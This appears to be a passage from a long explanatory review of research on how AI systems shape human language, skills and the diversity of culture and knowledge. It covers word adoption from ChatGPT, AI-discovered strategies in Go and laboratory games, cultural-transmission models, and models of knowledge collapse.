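The comparison removes trends that "delve" shares with the other words. For instance, longer episodes would make almost any word more likely to appear at least once, so they would raise the synthetic control too. The team also ran the analysis on each of the 100 comparison words as if ChatGPT had favoured it, and none departed as far from its own control as "delve" did. When they tested 28 earlier months as ChatGPT's supposed release date, the 36 favoured words showed no change in trend. This makes it unlikely that ChatGPT had merely picked up words already becoming fashionable.

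A synthetic control cannot rule out another cause that arrived at about the same time and affected the same words. It also assumes that ChatGPT did not affect the comparison words. The method underestimates ChatGPT's effect if ChatGPT made those words more common too, and overestimates it if ChatGPT made them rarer.

The estimate also combines the two steps of transmission, since a podcaster may have picked up "delve" from ChatGPT, from an article written with its help or from a colleague. Yakura and colleagues simulated a version of the voter model with one committed source connected to many people, and the source's favoured word also reached people who had no contact with it. The simulation shows that indirect spread is possible, but the podcast data don't measure how much of it happened.

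The use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and then fell. In the last six months of data, it was 15 per cent below its synthetic control in science and technology podcasts and 35 per cent below in the sample of all categories. Newer models also use the word less. Editing scientific abstracts with GPT-3.5 raised the odds that one contained "delve" about 380-fold. GPT-4o raised them 40-fold, and GPT-5 brought them slightly below the human level. But the decline in speech began while GPT-4o still heavily overused the word, and losing a source would not by itself push a word below its old level. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid "delve" once it became known as a sign of AI-written text, which would mean that B in the formula above had turned negative.

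"Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their predicted levels, although GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the words typical of earlier models. This could be because people now pass these words to one another, but older AI-written text and other companies' models could also be keeping them in use.

### A guessing game with a chatbot

Yakura and colleagues tested the first step directly in an experiment with 496 people. Each participant played 12 rounds of a game with a chatbot. In each round, the chatbot described one of six pictures, and the participant had to find it and then describe the correct picture aloud. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use one word, chosen at random, from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup".

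During the game, participants used a word in 61 per cent of cases if the chatbot had used it, and in 17 per cent if the chatbot had used its synonym. After three minutes of arithmetic and puzzles, they described new pictures without the chatbot, and the figures were 58 and 23 per cent. Finally, participants chose which of two words they preferred, and picked the chatbot's in 63 per cent of cases. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

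Random assignment means that the chatbot's words caused the difference, which the podcast data cannot establish as firmly. The experiment covers only a few minutes, though, and people adopt one another's words in conversation to a similar degree. Participants presumably already knew both words in most pairs, so they changed which one they used rather than learning a new one.

### From words to beliefs

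Researchers can count words in old recordings much more easily than they can measure past beliefs, so they might use changes in vocabulary as an early sign of changes in belief. One argument for this is that opinions might spread in a similar way to words. People adopted the chatbot's words without noticing, and the biased writing suggestions described earlier shifted attitudes in people who mostly did not notice the bias.

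People have little reason to resist a synonym. Someone who says "mug" instead of "cup" doesn't contradict anything they believe, and their friends understand both words. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, this person's attachment to their first choice would be close to zero. People hold on to their opinions more firmly, and eight weeks of hidden persuasion about basic income hardly changed people's opinions of it. A person can also start saying "meticulous" without valuing careful work any more than before.

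Word counts are therefore better evidence of people's contact with AI-written text and their readiness to imitate it than of their beliefs. To use vocabulary as a warning sign that views are changing, researchers would have to show that the people whose vocabulary changes most also change their views most. Neither the podcast study nor the experiment measured views.

### A strategy that people rarely find

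The second step of transmission is easier to study in the laboratory, where researchers can remove the AI and see what people keep. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, did this with 1,155 people who made ten moves through a network, gaining or losing points with each move. Players who always took the best immediate reward could earn at most 2,000 points. Those who first accepted three losses of 50 points reached moves worth 400 points each and could earn up to 2,650.

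The researchers formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of the groups, three players in the first generation were AI agents, which had found the better strategy by trial and error in about five minutes of training. All players in later generations were human. They saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, watched that player's moves on four networks and practised copying them. They knew this player might be a machine but did not know whether it was. Every network was new to them, so they had to learn a general strategy rather than a particular route.

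Of the 600 people in the groups without AI, one discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed groups, people in the second generation could copy the machines directly, and at least one person in every group learned the strategy. From the third generation on, people could learn only from other people. Nine of the 15 groups still had the strategy in the last generation. In each later generation of the mixed groups, between 30 and 50 per cent of people described the idea of accepting losses in their own words, so many understood the strategy and were not just copying moves.

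The mixed groups' lead over the all-human groups shrank from 405 points in the second generation to 229 in the last. Six of the 15 mixed groups lost the strategy, which had to pass from person to person three times, so the risk of losing it was about 16 per cent each time. At that rate, only about one mixed group in nine would still have it ten generations later. This is a rough estimate because it is based on only 15 groups, and a larger population would be less likely to lose a strategy because more people would know it.

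### Three conditions for lasting adoption

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's discovery lasts in human culture under three conditions:

- People rarely make the discovery themselves.
- They can learn it and pass it on.
- They can see that it works better.

In pilot tests, people found simple strategies on their own but could not learn strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. In computer simulations, the better strategy also did not last when agents had trouble telling who was doing well.

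AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, fails the second condition. Scientists use its predictions, but according to Brinkmann and colleagues, it has not yet given them new intuitions about how proteins fold. People therefore have to keep using the system to benefit from its skill.

The conditions fit techniques better than words. "Delve" was in the dictionary long before ChatGPT, and using it doesn't raise anyone's score. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people take such words from a chatbot because they sound articulate. This advantage depends on what listeners think, so it can become a disadvantage within a couple of years, as seems to have happened with "delve". The network strategy couldn't lose its advantage this way, because that advantage came from the rules of the task.

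### An earlier experiment in which the effect faded

Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, found no lasting effect in a similar task. Their 177 participants played in chains of eight players. Each player saw the previous player's route through a network and then chose their own. In half of the chains, an algorithm took the second position. The researchers designed it to perform about as well as people but to accept large losses more readily.

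On networks where avoiding losses was a mistake, the person directly after the algorithm scored 31 points more than players in the same position in all-human chains. The next person scored 13 points more, which could be chance, and after that there was no detectable difference. People copied about 17 per cent fewer moves from the algorithm than from a human player with the same score. They did not know which routes came from an algorithm, so distrust of machines cannot explain this. They also copied less from human routes that included large losses, so the routes themselves seem to have put them off.

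A strategy is easily lost when it passes along a chain of single learners. Suppose each learner who watches a strategy picks it up 30 per cent of the time. The strategy then survives three steps with a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. If eight people watch at each step, the probability that at least one of them learns it is 94 per cent. The strategy then survives three steps 84 per cent of the time, provided everyone in each new generation learns from a person who succeeded.

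In the 2026 experiment, 87 per cent of learners chose the highest scorer they could see, so one successful player could teach many others. Those learners also watched four demonstrations and practised copying them, and the strategy had a larger and clearer payoff. The two experiments differ in all these ways, so comparing them does not show which difference mattered most.

### Go after AlphaGo

Go offers evidence over a longer period, because professionals have kept records of their games for centuries. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo calculated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play its most famous move, the 37th of the second game. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* uses this move as an example of machine knowledge that people lack.

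For *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used a Go program newer than AlphaGo to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, the first new move of a game scored on average 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index, compared with 0.09 points lower afterwards.

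Go players did more than memorise the programs' moves. About 60 per cent of their moves differed from the program's top-rated move, and the quality of these moves improved too. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, although by move 21 nearly every game has reached a sequence that nobody has played before. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) reports that professionals now also maintain positions in which different parts of the board depend more strongly on one another, as the programs do.

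The first moves changed much less. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analysed 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024. The mix of opening moves shifted abruptly in 2018, but within a few years the pace of change returned to its earlier level. The main families of openings are still those that players developed during the twentieth century. This is compatible with the improvement Shin and colleagues found, because Beheim looked mainly at the first two moves, where eight combinations account for 90 per cent of all games. Programs that learned without human games also arrived at many of the openings people already used, so players had less to learn from them in this part of the game.

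It is harder to tell whether players learned the new ideas from programs or from one another. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarises research that dates the improvement to early 2017, when a free Go program became available, rather than to AlphaGo's victory the year before. Young players gained most. Professionals serving in the South Korean army, who had no access to the program, did not improve significantly. This suggests that studying with a program mattered more than playing or watching people who had done so, although military service may also have left these players less time to train.

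Go players learn from one another. Beheim cites evidence that they choose some moves partly because those moves are popular. In 1996 the celebrated player Go Seigen criticised an increasingly common opening move, and it soon vanished from professional play even though players had won a respectable share of games with it. A move that a program invented could spread or disappear in the same way. But professionals can now check their games with a program whenever they like, so game records do not show how much of the new style they would keep without one.

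## Whether learning from the same AI makes people more alike

Go professionals who study with the same few programs are an example of what researchers of cultural evolution call one-to-many transmission, in which one source passes ideas and practices to many learners. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman concluded that this kind of transmission changes a culture quickly and makes its members more alike. A chatbot can reach far more learners than any human teacher, but it can also give different people different answers.

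### One teacher for a whole group

Aoki, Lehmann and Feldman (2011), in *Rates of cultural change and patterns of cultural accumulation in stochastic models*, compared learning from a single teacher with random copying. In both versions of their model, people join a group one at a time and learn a variant, and after each arrival another member dies. Under random copying, each newcomer learns from a random member. With a single teacher, every newcomer copies that teacher, and when the teacher dies, a random survivor takes over. The table shows what happens to a new variant that starts with one person and is no better or worse than the old one.

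| First user of the new variant | Chance that it takes over, 25 people | Chance that it takes over, 125 people | Generations it then needs, 25 people | Generations it then needs, 125 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, under random copying | 4% | 0.8% | 24 | 124 |
| The teacher | 52% | 50.4% | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| Someone other than the teacher | 2% | 0.4% | 5.1 | 6.8 |

The teacher's variant has about an even chance because, on average, half of the group has learned it by the time the teacher dies, and the next teacher is a random member of the group.

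A teacher also holds back other people's inventions, which are half as likely to take over as they would be if people copied one another at random. Aoki and colleagues show that if everyone invents at the same rate, the two effects cancel out, and new variants replace old ones no faster in the long run than they would without a teacher. A teacher who invents twice as often as everyone else raises the long-run rate of replacement by about half. The loss of variety is more certain than the gain in speed. By their calculation, a group with one teacher, however large, has an effective size of about 2.26, so chance removes variants as quickly as it would among two or three people copying one another.

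### Adding an AI source to random copying

Most people who use an AI system also learn from other people. Suppose that each generation has N learners, and that a share c of them copy an AI system while the others each copy a random person from the previous generation. The system offers everyone the same variant, which it has taken from a random member of that generation. Two learners both copy the system with probability c². They both copy people with probability (1 − c)², and in that case they pick the same person with probability 1/N. The probability that they learn from the same source is therefore about

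c² + (1 − c)²/N.

Without AI, this probability is 1/N, so a population with AI keeps as much variety as an all-human population of size M, where M is 1 divided by the expression above. For c = 0.1 and a million people, the first term is 0.01 and the second is less than a millionth, so M is about 100. M would still be about 100 for a billion people, because almost all matches come from the AI.

If a share u of learners invent something new instead of copying, the effective number of variants is about 1 + 2uM. This is the number of equally common variants that would give two people the same chance of matching as the actual mix does. If one learner in 100 invents, a million people keep about 20,000 variants without AI and about three with it.

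If the AI system offers k equally common variants instead of one, two of its users get the same variant only 1/k of the time. The first term becomes c²/k, and when c is 0.1, M rises to about 100 × k. The next table gives M for a million people.

| Share of learners who copy the AI system | 1 variant | 10 variants | 100 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900 | 91,000 | 505,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 1,000 | 9,900 |
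| 50% | 4 | 40 | 400 |

The variety of a system's answers therefore matters as much as its reach. If half the population copies a system that offers 100 variants, more variety remains than if a tenth copies a system that offers only one. The formula squares reach, so if the share of people who copy a system doubles, the system has to offer four times as many variants to preserve the same variety.

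These figures assume that the system draws its variants from the population again in every generation, roughly as a developer might do by retraining it on new human text. A system that always offers the same variant reduces variety more. With c = 0.1 and one learner in 100 inventing a new variant, about 91 per cent of people end up using the system's variant. The model also assumes that people copy whatever they meet, so anyone who changes or rejects an AI system's suggestion counts only partly towards c.

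### How varied AI answers are

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the variety of answers from 27 systems released between late 2022 and 2025. They asked each system about 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop, using 200 different requests per topic. A language model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and software grouped the claims that meant the same thing. The researchers then calculated the Hill–Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species:

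D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the share of claims that belong to group i. If all the groups are equally common, D is the number of groups. A larger sample turns up more rare claims, so Wright and colleagues trimmed the samples until each covered about the same fraction of what its source would eventually produce.

AI answers became more varied over the three years in every family of models except Alibaba's Qwen, with the largest jumps in Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5. This contradicts the expectation that the answers would stay uniform or become more so. But every system's answers were less varied than the top 40 pages of a Google search on the topic. The search pages had an average diversity of 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied system. GPT-5 was therefore about 16 per cent less varied than search. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow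 slice of knowledge* (2026) mistakenly gives this shortfall as 18.7 per cent, which is how much more varied search was than GPT-5.

The average system was much further behind. Diversity averaged about 940 when systems answered from memory and about 1,600 when they also received search results. Small models scored about 220 higher than medium-sized ones, and large models about 190 lower. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more, which narrows the range of what they write on a topic.

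In the copying formula, reducing k by 16 per cent has the same effect as raising c by 9 per cent, for example from 10 to 10.9 per cent of learners. A fall from 3,110 to 940 is equivalent to raising c by about four-fifths. These comparisons are rough because Hill–Shannon diversity gives more weight to rare answers than the copying model does. Suppose a system gives one answer half of the time and spreads the other half evenly over 50 answers. Its Hill–Shannon diversity is 14, but in the copying model it is equivalent to only about four equally common variants, because two users will often both get the popular answer.

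The comparison with search may understate the gap, since 40 pages are a small part of the web. It also concerns what many users see collectively rather than what each one sees. A person who reads one chatbot answer might otherwise have read only one page. Wright and colleagues did not measure whether the claims were accurate or relevant, so a high diversity score does not mean the answers were good. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* points out that even an AI system that answers correctly can narrow what people learn if it always gives the same one of several valid explanations.

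### Better single works and less varied collections

A system with a narrow range of ideas can still improve each user's work. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a language model made individual stories more novel and useful, especially those by the least creative writers, but also made the stories more alike. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4's essays did. But AI does not always raise novelty. *One Tool, One Taste?* also describes a contest to solve a practical problem, in which people working without AI proposed more novel solutions, while AI-assisted solutions scored higher on feasibility and value.

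In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) tested whether it matters which part of the work AI does. They asked 644 people to write metaphors for four experiences, such as sitting through a boring class, and to explain each metaphor briefly. One group worked without AI. A second group first saw five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o, which they could use, change or ignore. A third group invented their own metaphors and received AI suggestions only for the explanations. The table gives the average similarity between a metaphor and the centre of all the others on the same topic, so a lower number means more variety.

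| Condition | Native English writers | Non-native writers |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI suggested only explanations | 0.426 | 0.409 |

AI-suggested metaphors clearly reduced variety. Non-native writers contributed more variety than native writers without AI, but this difference was no longer detectable when AI supplied the ideas. The difference did not change by a statistically significant amount between the two conditions, so the experiment does not establish that AI removed the difference.

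Independent raters scored the metaphors from 0 to 100 without knowing which ones involved AI. AI-suggested metaphors raised the scores for aptness and explanation by between three and four points for both native and non-native writers. They raised novelty and surprise by almost five points among native writers but had no clear effect on either among non-native writers. The gains in novelty came mostly from improvements to the weakest metaphors. A writer who wants a higher score therefore has a reason to accept AI ideas, even though the metaphors as a whole become less varied.

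Dong and Yakura found that people who wrote their own metaphors and used AI only for the explanations produced about as varied a set of metaphors as people without AI. But with the explanations included, this group's work was significantly more uniform than work done without AI, and no more varied than the work of people who used AI for both. AI help with wording preserved the variety of ideas but reduced the variety of expression. Less varied expression probably matters more in a collection of poems than in a list of engineering proposals.

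Dong and Yakura also had language models imitate each writer, using details such as age, education and first language. Every collection of simulated writing was less varied than the least varied human collection. The most varied, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, had about three-quarters of the variety found in the writing of people who worked without AI. GPT-4o mini approached human variety only at a setting where one word in seven was gibberish.

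Using models from several companies may not add much variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real requests that have many acceptable answers. Dong and Yakura cite their finding that different families of models give very similar answers to such requests. In the copying model, systems that give the same answer count as one source, so c is the share of learners who use any of them.

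### What a person adds to a chain of AI writers

AI systems increasingly carry out most stages of a task, with a person involved in only one. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied stories produced in six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. For some stories, a different person did each stage, and for others, GPT-4 Turbo did them all. In four other arrangements, people did one kind of task and AI did the rest. After excluding work that showed signs of outside AI help, the researchers had 427 versions of the stories, with contributions from 333 people.

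Raters gave the all-AI stories an average of 5.10 out of 7 for creativity, compared with 4.35 for the all-human stories. But the all-human stories were more varied. Li and colleagues measured variety as the average difference in meaning between stories written from the same prompt.

| What people did | Variety |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.53 |
| Revising | 0.40 |
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Drafting | 0.28 |
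| Reviewing | 0.21 |
| Nothing | 0.19 |

A human plan almost doubled the variety of an otherwise automated chain. Human drafts began with about as much extra variety as drafts based on human plans, but lost more of it when AI revised them. Human reviews made no detectable difference, because the AI could ignore the advice. None of the mixed arrangements differed reliably from the all-AI chains in creativity.

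Human revisers more often removed parts of the plot or changed their role, while AI revisers mostly reworded or elaborated what was already there, according to a language model's analysis of the changes. Two all-AI chains written from the same prompt both feature a researcher who treats a conscious machine as a replacement for his lost daughter.

Two results suggest that people don't always add variety. Stories in the all-human chains became more alike as people revised one another's work, with variety falling by 0.11 between the draft and the final version. In the all-AI chains, variety rose by 0.02, although Li and colleagues think this came mainly from changes in wording. So some convergence comes from passing work along a chain, whether people or AI do it. The exact figures come from an old model, four prompts and about 24 chains per arrangement.

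### When mixed groups explore more

In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) found that contact with AI can also make people's contributions more varied. In their game, players tried to guess a hidden word and learned after each guess how close it was in meaning. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and a player saw the best guess from the previous rounds. People played every round in some games, Gemini 2.5 Flash played every round in others, and in mixed games each round was randomly assigned to a person or the AI. The players did not know that AI was taking part.

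In AI-only games, 37 per cent of the words were distinct, compared with 58 per cent in mixed games, and all-human games were the most varied. These results agree with the prediction, but people in mixed games guessed a larger share of unique words than people in all-human games, and the AI guessed a larger share than it did when playing only with copies of itself. Mixed games were less varied than all-human games because the AI, which repeated itself more than people did, played about half of the rounds.

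The mixed groups also scored higher than both the human groups and the AI-only groups. Their best score per round averaged 87.8, against 65.3 for the AI-only groups. The AI playing alone stayed close to the previous best guess in 99 per cent of rounds, even when that guess was poor. People were more willing to try something unrelated after a bad hint, which gave the AI better places to search. Mixing Gemini with GPT-5.1 raised the score only to 72.8, less than half the gain from mixing people with AI.

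People in this game used AI guesses as starting points and could see from their score when an idea was not working. In the metaphor experiment, writers saw finished ideas and had no such feedback. Random copying describes the metaphor experiment better than the game. It also fits poorly with two results described earlier. People's opinions did not become more alike after they discussed policy with ordinary chatbots, and adding eight AI agents to a description game made the group agree less. An experiment by Shiiku and colleagues followed creative writing in networks over time. According to Li and colleagues' summary, writing became less varied in AI-only networks, while writing in mixed networks started at lower quality but gradually improved and balanced quality with variety.

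### Alike within a society or across societies

Members of a society can become more alike while the society remains different from others. Imagine two societies of a million people each. As before, a tenth of learners copy an AI system that offers one variant per generation, one learner in 100 invents something new, and nobody invents the same thing twice. The societies have no other contact with each other. The table shows how likely two people are to use the same variant in the long run.

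| | Two people in the same society | Two people in different societies |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 in 20,000 | Never |
| A separate AI system for each society | 1 in 3 | Never |
| One AI system for both | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |

When two societies use separate AI systems, variety falls within each society, but the societies stay as different from each other as before. If they share one system instead, people from different societies become as likely to match as people from the same society.

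A small society can gain internal variety from a shared system. By the same reasoning, an isolated village of 50 people keeps an effective number of only about two variants. If a tenth of its learners copy a system that brings in 100 new, equally common variants from outside each generation, the effective number rises to about 14, but the village becomes less distinct from the rest of the world.

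Human societies can differ from one another while the people within each are alike. *Cultural transmission among hunter-gatherers* (Hewlett, Boyette and colleagues, 2024) describes camps where children learn the same skills and norms from many of the people they live with. In theory, this group transmission produces both the similarity within societies and the differences between them, and it preserves each society's culture. An AI system would have these effects only if its answers in each place drew on local knowledge.

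For eight countries, Wright and colleagues checked whether claims in AI answers also appeared in the English Wikipedia or in the Wikipedia of the country's own language. The answers reflected the English version significantly more for five countries, and the local version significantly more for none. American topics were better represented than those of any other country. Giving the systems search results did not correct the imbalance. It helped most for countries where the search results were varied. The United States was among them, perhaps because the researchers searched from there.

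The study tested only English answers, and the many people who use chatbots in other languages, such as Polish or Arabic, might receive more local knowledge. However, the evidence on values is consistent with the evidence on facts. Wright and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that AI output matched the opinions and beliefs of only a small part of the world's population. The writing-chain paper by Li and colleagues also cites research in which AI assistance moved culturally distinctive writing towards styles that were more common in the model's output. That research comes closer to showing directly that differences between societies are shrinking, because it examined what people wrote and not only what AI systems offered them.

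Using AI in one's first language may preserve some of these differences. In the metaphor experiment, 84 of the 228 non-native writers with access to AI chose to work in their first language and had the AI translate their work into English. Across the two AI conditions, average similarity was 0.421 for these writers, 0.427 for non-native writers who worked in English and 0.442 for native speakers. The trend was statistically significant, but the writers chose which language to use, so those who chose their first language may have differed in other ways. Dong and Yakura suggest that people who think in their first language draw on metaphors and associations that English lacks, and recommend translating only at the end.

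## Whether knowledge keeps accumulating

Cumulative culture is knowledge and skill that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. It depends on variety, because people improve a technique by trying different versions and keeping the best. If AI makes people's work more alike, it could slow the growth of knowledge. But AI can also spread good ideas quickly and discover new ones, and models that include these effects give more hopeful results.

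### Copying the best performer

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) models how a population can improve a skill even though most learners become less skilled than their teacher. In every generation, N learners try to copy the most skilled person they know of. Most fall short, because a skill such as making a barbed spear is hard to work out from watching. A few do better than their teacher through luck or experiment, and the best of them becomes the next generation's teacher.

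Let L be the typical loss in copying and s the spread of learners' results. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail towards high skill. The average skill then changes in each generation by

−L + s(0.577 + ln N).

The best of N people is on average s ln N above the population's mean, where s measures how widely skill varies. Learners who copy this person typically end up L below them, but a few do unusually well, which raises the learners' average by 0.577s. With L = 7, s = 1 and N = 1,000, the best performer is 6.9 points above the mean, and average skill grows by 0.48 points per generation. If s falls by 10 per cent and nothing else changes, average skill shrinks by 0.26 points per generation, and the share of learners who surpass the teacher falls from about one in 1,100 to one in 2,400.

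Setting the change to zero gives the number of learners a population needs to keep a skill:

N* = e^(L/s − 0.577).

This is about 620 at s = 1 and 1,340 at s = 0.9.

Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians lost several technologies over thousands of years. Rising seas cut their island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Bone tools became rarer and disappeared from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tools, while Aboriginal people across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. In this account, isolation reduced the number of people who could learn from one another. If that number falls from 4,000 to 1,000, a skill with L = 8 and s = 1 goes from growing by 0.87 points per generation to shrinking by 0.52. An easier skill, with L = 5, still grows by 2.48 points, which fits the evidence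 that stone tools improved slightly over the same period.

Some archaeologists argue instead that Tasmanians gave up certain technologies because they no longer needed them. Henrich replies that people in Tierra del Fuego, whose climate was similar, used bone tools, nets and sewn clothing.

### AI that replaces effort and AI that supports it

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) extends this model to generative AI. It assumes that AI reduces both the copying loss and the spread of results. The assumed reductions are larger when people use AI as a substitute, letting it produce most of the work, than when they use it as a complement, asking it for suggestions but producing most of the work themselves.

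In one of their simulations, complementary use lowers L by 20 per cent and s by 5 per cent, while substitution halves both. The table shows the formula's results with these reductions for 1,000 learners who all use AI in the same way. The values for the easier skill come from the simulation (L = 1, s = 0.5), and those for the harder skill come from the earlier example (L = 7, s = 1).

| Use of AI | Growth per generation, easier skill | Growth per generation, harder skill |
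|---|---|---|
| None | 2.74 | 0.48 |
| Complement | 2.76 | 1.51 |
| Substitute | 1.37 | 0.24 |

Complementary use triples the growth of the harder skill, because copying losses had nearly cancelled out that growth. The effect of AI depends on how much it lowers L and how much it lowers s. If AI lowers L by 20 per cent, the easier skill grows more slowly only if s falls by more than about 5 per cent, and the harder skill only if s falls by more than about 19 per cent. In the earlier example, where a 10 per cent fall in s made skill shrink, a 4 per cent fall in L would have prevented the decline.

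People still have a reason to choose substitution. If everyone copies the same top performer of the easier skill, people who use AI as a substitute end up 0.36 points below that performer on average, compared with 0.53 for those who use it as a complement and 0.71 for those without AI. Substitution therefore spreads when people imitate others who do better, but it leaves the next generation with a less exceptional performer to learn from. In the simulations, populations that adopted substitution were ahead at first, but those that adopted complementary use overtook them after 18 generations.

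Zhong and colleagues then tested whether competition between groups could favour complementary use. They divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups: one without AI, one where a tenth of the members used it as a complement and one where a tenth used it as a substitute. People learned skills within their own group but could adopt the AI habits of more successful people elsewhere. Substitution took over when there were no group boundaries, but strong boundaries gave the complementary group time to build better skills before the others copied its habits. In the wider set of runs, this happened only when more than about 90 per cent of contacts were within the group.

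Few companies or countries are so closed. A worker can also see within a day that a colleague finishes reports faster with AI, but may need years to notice that a whole organisation has stopped improving.

There is little direct evidence for the model. Zhong and colleagues note that researchers often cite the original version without testing it, and that their own version adds assumptions about AI that need to be tested in experiments. The model also leaves out two effects that could outweigh the loss of variety. If AI halves the time each generation takes to learn, a skill can grow half as much per generation and still grow as fast per year as before. AI could also help learners find better people to copy. For the harder skill, widening the search from 1,000 people to a million would keep growth at 0.48 even if s fell by 48 per cent. But Zhong and colleagues doubt that a wider search would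 change which kind of use is better in the long run.

### How good advice could lead to knowledge collapse

AI may also change how much people try to learn. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu and colleagues model people as choosing how much effort to put into learning, whereas in the AI aggregator model nobody looks for new evidence.

In their model, a good decision requires general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor, for example, has to know how diseases work and what is wrong with this patient. Working through the case teaches the doctor about the patient and adds a little to what the profession knows. The doctor benefits from learning about the patient but hardly at all from adding to shared knowledge, because one person's contribution is tiny. If an AI system gives accurate advice about the patient, the doctor has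 much less reason to work through the case and so contributes less to shared knowledge.

Let X be the precision of general knowledge, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. If people's effort adds an amount g in one period, and v measures how much the world changes before the next, then

1/X′ = 1/(X + g) + v.

Without new effort, general knowledge falls towards zero as old knowledge goes out of date. Having less of it also makes effort less rewarding, because someone who does not understand a disease gains little from studying a patient's symptoms. Knowledge collapse is the outcome where this cycle continues until no general knowledge is left.

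The cycle can end in collapse on its own only if effort is very sensitive to its personal benefit. The elasticity of effort is roughly the percentage by which people reduce their effort when that benefit falls by 1 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a small stock of knowledge shrinks to nothing if the elasticity is above 4 and recovers if it is below. When a small stock halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. The benefit of effort falls by about 29 per cent, which at an elasticity of 4 also reduces the effort people make to a quarter. At a higher elasticity, their effort falls faster than the amount needed.

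When the elasticity is above 4, the outcome also depends on the accuracy of AI advice. Up to a certain accuracy, a society that starts with enough general knowledge can keep a high level of it, though more accurate advice lowers that level and raises the amount needed at the start. Above that accuracy, general knowledge collapses from any starting point. When the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge settles at a single positive level, which gradually falls as advice becomes more accurate.

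In the long run, people may therefore benefit from moderately accurate advice but be harmed by very accurate advice. This conclusion depends on the strong assumption that knowledge of a particular case is worth nothing without general knowledge.

### Proposed remedies

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could add noise to AI advice to make it less accurate. If general knowledge had already declined, the regulator would first suppress the advice completely while people rebuilt that knowledge. The regulator would then allow advice up to the accuracy that gives the highest long-run welfare.

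The regulator would have little room for error. As the knowledge-sharing community grows, the best accuracy approaches a fixed fraction of the accuracy that causes collapse. For elasticities above 4, this fraction is more than 80 per cent. A regulator who overestimated the collapse threshold by a quarter could therefore set the limit too high to prevent collapse.

Better ways of sharing and pooling what people learn carry no such risk. In the basic model, they always raise welfare because they make each person's effort add more to general knowledge. Training requirements for professions such as medicine could also help by keeping effort from falling too far. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) consider limits on AI accuracy politically unworkable and favour better pooling of validated human knowledge.

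### Whether people stop contributing

Whether collapse is possible depends on the elasticity of effort, but Kallel and El Louadi point out that the original paper does not estimate it. An elasticity of 4 means that a 10 per cent fall in the benefit of effort reduces effort by about a third. Curiosity, professional pride and rules at work could make people less responsive than that.

Kallel and El Louadi also review evidence from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to similar websites. This fits the idea that people contribute less to shared knowledge once AI answers their questions. But programmers may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company documents. They may also spend the time they save on harder problems and share those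 solutions, and if they did this consistently, the collapse mechanism would fail.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model contains only identical people who each live for one period and learn for their own immediate benefit. Human generations overlap, and older people pass on knowledge because they care about their dependants, apprentices or reputation. Some teachers and scholars also work mainly on general knowledge. AI advice on particular cases does not remove these motives. Robbins compares people who pass on knowledge to the grandmothers who, according to some anthropologists, helped humans evolve long lives by supporting younger relatives.

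A steady contribution from such people would prevent general knowledge from reaching zero, however little everyone else contributed. If they add a constant amount g in each period and nobody else adds anything, the equation above settles where

X² + gX = g/v.

The table gives the result for v = 0.1. Its last column is the chance that a person's estimate of the general facts is close enough to be useful in the model.

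| Contribution per period (g) | Long-run precision (X) | Chance of a useful estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 67% |
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 42% |
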